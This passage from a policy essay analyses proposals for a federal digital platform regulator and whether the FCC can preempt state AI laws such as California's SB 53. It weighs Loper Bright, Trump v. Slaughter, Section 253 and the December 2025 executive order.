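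Senators Elizabeth Warren (D-MA) and Lindsey Graham (R-SC) introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act on 27 July 2023. Their commission would share jurisdiction with the FTC and the Justice Department, according to Warren's office (*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech*, 2023). It would also cover privacy and national security. In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, Lenhart (2023) presented the 158-page bill as a plan to license AI among other technologies. If only the largest platforms needed a license, university laboratories would avoid the cost that worries Feld.

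In January 2024 the four senators wrote to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, who had been holding meetings on AI. They told him that "this moment requires a new federal agency" (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024). Neither bill had advanced when Feld and Macpherson published their paper fifteen months later.

### Capture

A regulator that deals with the same few companies every day may come to share their views, which economists call regulatory capture. Public Knowledge was warning about capture when it said the FCC might favor the networks, and the warning applies equally to a commission that spends decades supervising Google and Meta.

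The group's main safeguard is that Congress should not override the states or existing agencies, so that a state attorney general could still act if the commission did nothing. The overlap between agencies then looks more sensible, since a company would have to win over several regulators instead of one. But this would not make a captured commission do its job. The FCC's refusal in 2002 to write location privacy rules shows how much can go wrong when an agency with a clear mandate does not act.

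### Loper Bright

In June 2024, shortly before the workshop, the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. According to Broadband Breakfast, Feld and Macpherson acknowledged that rulings such as this one had made it harder for Congress to delegate power.

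The difficulty would arise if Congress told the commission to regulate "digital platforms" and said nothing about chatbots. Under *Chevron*, the commission could have decided that ChatGPT was a platform, and a court would have accepted that reading if it was reasonable. Now the court would choose the best reading itself, and the commission might lose. Congress can avoid the dispute by naming AI services in the law, as Bennet's second bill more or less does.

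Congress can still give an agency wide discretion if it does so clearly. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld the law that lets the FCC set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nondelegation and the Limits of Agency Authority* (2026) treats that decision and *Loper Bright* as parts of a consistent doctrine on delegation.

In *Working with Statutes*, Bernstein and Rodríguez (2025) argue that the Court was wrong about agencies. After interviewing dozens of officials, they conclude that agencies are uniquely skilled at making statutes work over many years. Their research supports Feld's faith in expert agencies, but an agency cannot win a case with it while *Loper Bright* stands. If anything, the ruling strengthens Feld and Macpherson's argument for a new statute, because stretching an old one to cover AI is now riskier.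 But it also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Feld wants an agency because Congress cannot foresee what AI will do, yet a technology that Congress did not foresee is the most likely to fall outside the statute's wording.

### Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. Feld and Macpherson proposed their independent commission a month after the firings, when the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* still protected FTC commissioners from being fired without cause.

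On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The Court counted the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue in federal court as executive power. The Digital Platform Commission would also write rules and sue. Congress could still create it, but almost certainly could not protect its members from dismissal. On the same day the Court upheld such protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new commission would not have.

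Congress has other ways to restrain a president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or require a supermajority for each decision. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside that party.

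These rules guard against a president who wants to misuse the commission, but they do little to stop one who wants it to do nothing. If the president fired the two minority members, the remaining three could not reach four votes, so the commission could not adopt a rule or open a case that needed a vote. The companies would have no working regulator until the Senate confirmed a new member. Since Feld worries mostly about agencies that fail to act, *Slaughter* weakens the proposal more than *Loper Bright* does.

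The ruling also changes the choice that the workshop debated. A commission and an executive agency are now much more alike, because the president can dismiss the head of either. A commission would still have several members who argue and vote, and a dissenter might tell the public what went wrong. The research body, the weakest option, may now be the only one that Congress could make independent. Roberts wrote that Congress may "establish independent agencies to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Congress might therefore put the researchers in a separate body and leave enforcement to an agency under the president. The researchers could then publish evidence of a harm even if the president did not want anyone to act on it.

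### Where the idea stands in late 2026

Congress has not created the commission. Federal AI policy rests largely on voluntary commitments by companies, though the government has also intervened case by case. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. An agency required to publish its rules and explain its decisions would at least let other companies know what to expect.

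Some technology executives now want a body modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in the summer, and Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, while an AI version would have no such laws to enforce or agency to oversee it.

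They want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect personal data. Lenhart had been on the panel that discussed Feld and Macpherson's paper at its launch. Both plans center on the argument that AI companies depend on cloud computing, app stores, search engines and data from the web, so a law aimed only at the most advanced models would not cover those markets.

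The idea gained some new support in the November midterm elections. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models, the most advanced AI systems (Marwick, 2026, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*). That agency would have a narrower job than the one Feld and Macpherson propose, and Congress could create it without addressing Amazon's treatment of its sellers or Facebook's power over its users. Creating either agency would require Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and after *Slaughter* Trump could dismiss its leaders.

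## 2025 and 2026: whether the FCC can override state AI laws

Feld and Macpherson wanted states to keep their own AI laws alongside a new federal regulator, but the Trump administration wanted fewer state AI laws and hoped to use the FCC to remove them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the FCC "evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with the agency's ability" to do its work under the Communications Act. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, then said at a Politico event that the review would start soon and might lead the agency to override state laws such as California's.

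Carr relied on Section 253 of the Act, which he said let the FCC step in "if a state or local law is prohibiting the deployment of 'modern infrastructure'". Feld replied in September 2025, shortly before the FCC's meeting on the 30th, in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* Preemption means that federal law or a valid federal rule displaces state law. Feld thought the FCC could not preempt these laws and that, on the precedents, the question "isn't even a close call", but added that the current Supreme Court might side with the administration anyway.

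### Feld's argument, step by step

The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but this power doesn't override state laws until Congress uses it. California, for instance, can ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even if the pigs come from another state. Feld therefore considers three ways that a law Congress has already passed might let the FCC override state AI laws.

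Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute. It can also regulate a field so completely that it leaves the states no room, but the Communications Act rules this out by expressly giving states a role. Or Congress can let an agency write rules, and a valid rule overrides any state law that contradicts it. Most of Feld's argument depends on the principle that an agency with no power to regulate something cannot stop the states from regulating it.

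The FCC has already lost a case on this point. When it moved broadband to Title I in 2018, under Chairman Ajit Pai, it also tried to bar states from writing stricter rules. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the new classification in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but struck down the bar on state rules, as Lawrence Spiwak recounts in his law review article *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* The court reasoned that by taking broadband out of Title II, the FCC had given up the authority it needed to impose such a bar.

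A later FCC returned broadband to Title II in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit undid this in 2025. Pai wanted to free broadband companies from regulation, and in doing so he left his successors without the power to protect those companies from the states. Feld calls this "my favorite irony" and had been warning the FCC about it since 2010.

The FCC could still invoke Section 253, because Congress did expressly override some state laws there. The section forbids any state or local requirement that bans a company from offering a telecommunications service or has "the effect of prohibiting" it from doing so. It does not contain the words "modern infrastructure". Neither an AI model nor the broadband connection people use to reach it is a telecommunications service. Feld accepts that the FCC can act where one network carries both broadband and a telecommunications service such as ordinary phone calls,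 but he considers AI "one step further removed".

That leaves ancillary authority, the FCC's power to act on a related matter when this is needed to carry out a task Congress assigned to it. Feld cites two D.C. Circuit rulings that limit this power. In *ALA v. FCC*, the agency had required copy protection in devices that receive broadcast television. The court held that the FCC's power did not extend to what happens before or after transmission. In *MPAA v. FCC*, the agency had ordered broadcasters to provide spoken descriptions of the picture for blind viewers. The court held that this compelled them to create particular content, which Congress had not authorized, and that the FCC could not justify the order as an extension of captions for deaf viewers.

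The rulings apply well to AI because a chatbot generates its answer before any network carries it, and the company trained and tested the model long before that.

### Whether AI is an information service

Feld also argues, more adventurously, that a chatbot may not be an information service at all. The Act defines an information service as one offered "via telecommunications". Feld reasons that broadband is no longer telecommunications, so a chatbot that reaches its users over broadband is not offered via telecommunications. The same reasoning would apply to any other application on the internet.

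This is probably wrong. Broadband can be an information service only if companies offer it via telecommunications, so it must involve some telecommunications. The Act distinguishes telecommunications, which is the transmission itself, from a telecommunications service, which is the offer of that transmission to the public for a fee. The Sixth Circuit decided that broadband companies do not make such an offer, but the transmission still takes place, and it carries a chatbot's answers.

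Feld's case against Carr doesn't depend on whether AI is an information service, since Section 253 protects only telecommunications services and AI isn't one either way. Twenty-three attorneys general disagreed with Feld about the label but reached the same result. In a filing that the California Attorney General published, they called AI an "established information service" and therefore outside Section 253. The label could still matter in one part of the country because of a line of cases about internet telephony.

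### Internet telephony and California's SB 53

The FCC has never decided which kind of service VoIP (phone calls over the internet) is, but it stopped Minnesota from regulating VoIP companies like telephone companies, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision in 2007. As Spiwak explains, a VoIP company had no practical way to know where its callers were, so it could not follow Minnesota's rules for calls within the state without also applying them to interstate calls, which the FCC regulates.

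Feld attributes the VoIP decision to ancillary authority. Spiwak attributes it to the "impossibility exception", which lets the FCC override a state rule when nobody can separate the local part of a service from the interstate part and the rule interferes with federal policy. The difference matters little here because both depend on the FCC's powers under existing statutes. In *Mozilla* the D.C. Circuit held that the exception "presupposes the existence of statutory authority to regulate", and ancillary authority likewise has to support a task that Congress has assigned to the FCC. The FCC could rely on its authority over telephone service in the VoIP case, because a VoIP call does the same job as a telephone call.

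In 2018 the Eighth Circuit went further, deciding that VoIP is an information service and that any state regulation of such a service "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation". Read literally, this would block state AI laws in the circuit's seven states if AI is an information service, and Feld's adventurous claim would then be useful. Feld does not discuss the ruling. The ruling is a weak basis for overriding AI laws because in 2019 the D.C. Circuit rejected similar reasoning about broadband, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch doubted that an agency's policy of not regulating counts as law.

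California's SB 53 is a very poor target for Carr to have picked, because it has little to do with communications service. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in late September 2025, and it requires developers of frontier models to report on catastrophic risk. It doesn't regulate phone calls, so a telephone company can offer exactly the same service as before, and nobody has to separate local calls from interstate ones to comply. The reports cover how a company handles its models, which under *ALA* is too far removed from transmission for the FCC to have ancillary authority. A carrier that trained a frontier model itself would have to file reports, but filing them would hardly stop it from connecting calls.

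### AI inside a carrier's own network

On 30 September 2025, the FCC opened two proceedings on state and local obstacles to building networks, one for wireless and one for wired service. *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm HWG, quotes the AI questions in both. In the wired inquiry, the FCC asked whether laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" were effectively prohibiting telecommunications service. In the wireless notice, it invited the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt such laws, which suggests that it had not settled on one. Carriers argued that AI had become part of how they manage networks, detect fraud and serve customers, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

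Suppose a state required a person to approve every automated decision that affects a customer's service. A mobile carrier's AI might change thousands of radio settings a minute, too many for any staff to approve. The carrier would have to switch the tool off, and more calls would fail. Section 253 covers any state requirement that has the effect of prohibiting a telecommunications service, whatever the requirement is about, so the carrier's lawyer would not need to show that AI is itself a telecommunications service.

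The FCC also reads "effect of prohibiting" broadly. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2026), its later proposal on wired networks, a state rule has that effect if it "materially" limits a company's ability to compete on fair terms. The agency reaffirmed this test in a 2018 order, and a federal appeals court upheld most of that order in 2020.

Feld's post doesn't answer this well. Feld writes that AI "doesn't touch a telecommunications service anywhere" and finds it hard to see which wireless applications a state AI law could interfere with. But in 2023, Feld's first example of "insanely boring technical" AI was a neural network that fits more traffic into a mobile carrier's spectrum.

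The carriers' argument would give the FCC only limited power over state AI laws, though. Section 253 lets the agency preempt a state law only "to the extent necessary to correct" the violation. In the hypothetical case, the state could no longer require human approval for radio settings, but it could still require it for hiring software or chatbots. The section also exempts state rules that treat competitors alike and are necessary for public safety or consumers' rights. The FCC would also have to identify an actual law that hampers a carrier in this way, and SB 53 does not.

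In the July 2023 remarks, Feld wanted the FCC to oversee AI inside networks, which is compatible with denying it power over AI in general. But Feld's rule links the power to regulate with the power to preempt. If the FCC can make carriers protect the location data that their AI collects, a later FCC can use the same power to replace a stricter state rule with a weak national one. The Sixth Circuit's ruling also makes the oversight Feld wanted harder, because it reduced the FCC's authority to protect broadband customers, and much of what a mobile network carries is broadband data.

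### Agreement from an opponent of state AI laws

Spiwak's agreement is the most useful support for Feld's reading because Spiwak would prefer the opposite policy. He runs the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, and describes state AI laws as a "metastasizing patchwork" that raises costs across the economy. He wants one national framework but thinks it "highly unlikely" that the FCC can provide it under the present Act, and he tells those who want preemption to ask Congress.

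Part of his evidence comes from an earlier fight in which the parties' roles were reversed. In 2015 the FCC under Tom Wheeler, who later took part in Feld and Macpherson's workshop, tried to override laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that limited city-owned broadband. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the agency the next year because Congress had not clearly authorized it to do so. The case is a loose parallel, and *Mozilla* a much closer one, because the 2015 fight concerned a state's control over its own cities, while SB 53 regulates private companies.

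Spiwak also sets out the dissent in *Mozilla*, which contains the best argument for a broader FCC power. Judge Stephen Williams thought it made no sense that the FCC could override state rules if it regulated an industry heavily but not if it regulated it lightly. He reasoned that Congress had given the agency that choice and must have wanted either decision to apply nationwide. This is a serious objection to the broadband ruling, but it doesn't apply to AI, because Congress never gave the FCC a choice about whether to regulate AI.

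Feld and Spiwak differ on whether Section 1302 of the communications code, also known as Section 706, gives the FCC any power. The section directs the FCC to encourage the spread of broadband. Feld thinks the 2025 ruling restored Pai's view that it is a statement of policy and gives the agency no power. Spiwak calls its status "murky" because the Sixth Circuit did not decide the point. Both conclude that it cannot support the preemption of state AI laws. Spiwak adds that stretching the Act could open a "Pandora's Box" of new FCC powers. That worry also follows from Feld's rule, since an FCC that could strike down AI laws could presumably write some too.

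In May 2025, before the Action Plan existed, the Congressional Research Service found that the FCC's power to preempt is "not boundless" and depends on whether the agency has jurisdiction over the service, as Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* reported. The attorneys general are less independent because they were defending their own states' laws, though Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) notes that two of them are Republicans. Their best point is that the FCC never defined AI. The term covers both a carrier's radio software and a chatbot, and the agency has a plausible claim to jurisdiction only over the radio software.

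### The executive order and what followed

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It instructed the FCC to "initiate a proceeding" on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would supersede conflicting state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026). Nat Purser, Feld's colleague at Public Knowledge, had responded to a draft of the order on the group's behalf. On 17 December Carr told senators he would be "open-minded" about the assignment, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order to ban* (2025).

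The order rests on a different theory from Carr's. His relies on Section 253, under which the FCC would remove a state rule that hinders a carrier. Under the order, the FCC would write its own reporting rule, which would override SB 53 wherever the two conflicted. This is the third of Feld's routes, and it fails for the same reason. The FCC has no power over AI developers, and although a president can tell it to open a proceeding, only Congress can expand its jurisdiction.

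In June 2026, the FCC took its next step on wired networks with four proposals on construction permits, none of which concerns state AI laws. It proposed that states and cities should normally decide on permits within 120 days and charge fees close to their actual costs. Free services that a city demands from a builder would count toward the fees, and the same limits would apply to networks that carry broadband as well as telecommunications.

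The last of them does follow the path Feld predicted, in which Carr would have to "find a telecommunications service in there somewhere" to reach broadband. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the final text gives state regulation of broadband prices as an example of a burden on such mixed networks. A state AI law is much less closely related to laying cable than broadband price regulation is. But the FCC also says in a footnote that it is considering acting on its own initiative against specific state and local requirements, so it has not ruled out acting against an AI law. The comment period ended on 5 November.

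By then other parts of the government had taken the lead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) reviews the year's attempts at preemption. It lists the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but no action by the FCC. The FTC's theory is that federal law implicitly displaces a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC objected that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, the same argument Feld makes about the FCC.

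In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Feld had described Carr's first remarks as "a shot across the bow", meant to discourage states from regulating. The lawsuits may not be why Colorado weakened its law, but federal pressure can affect state laws even without a valid preemption claim.

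Congress could settle the matter by statute, the first route Feld describes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers similar subjects. In November, Trahan proposed a change that would let stricter state laws stand.

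At a Washington conference on 1 December, panelists debated what legislation Congress should write. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".
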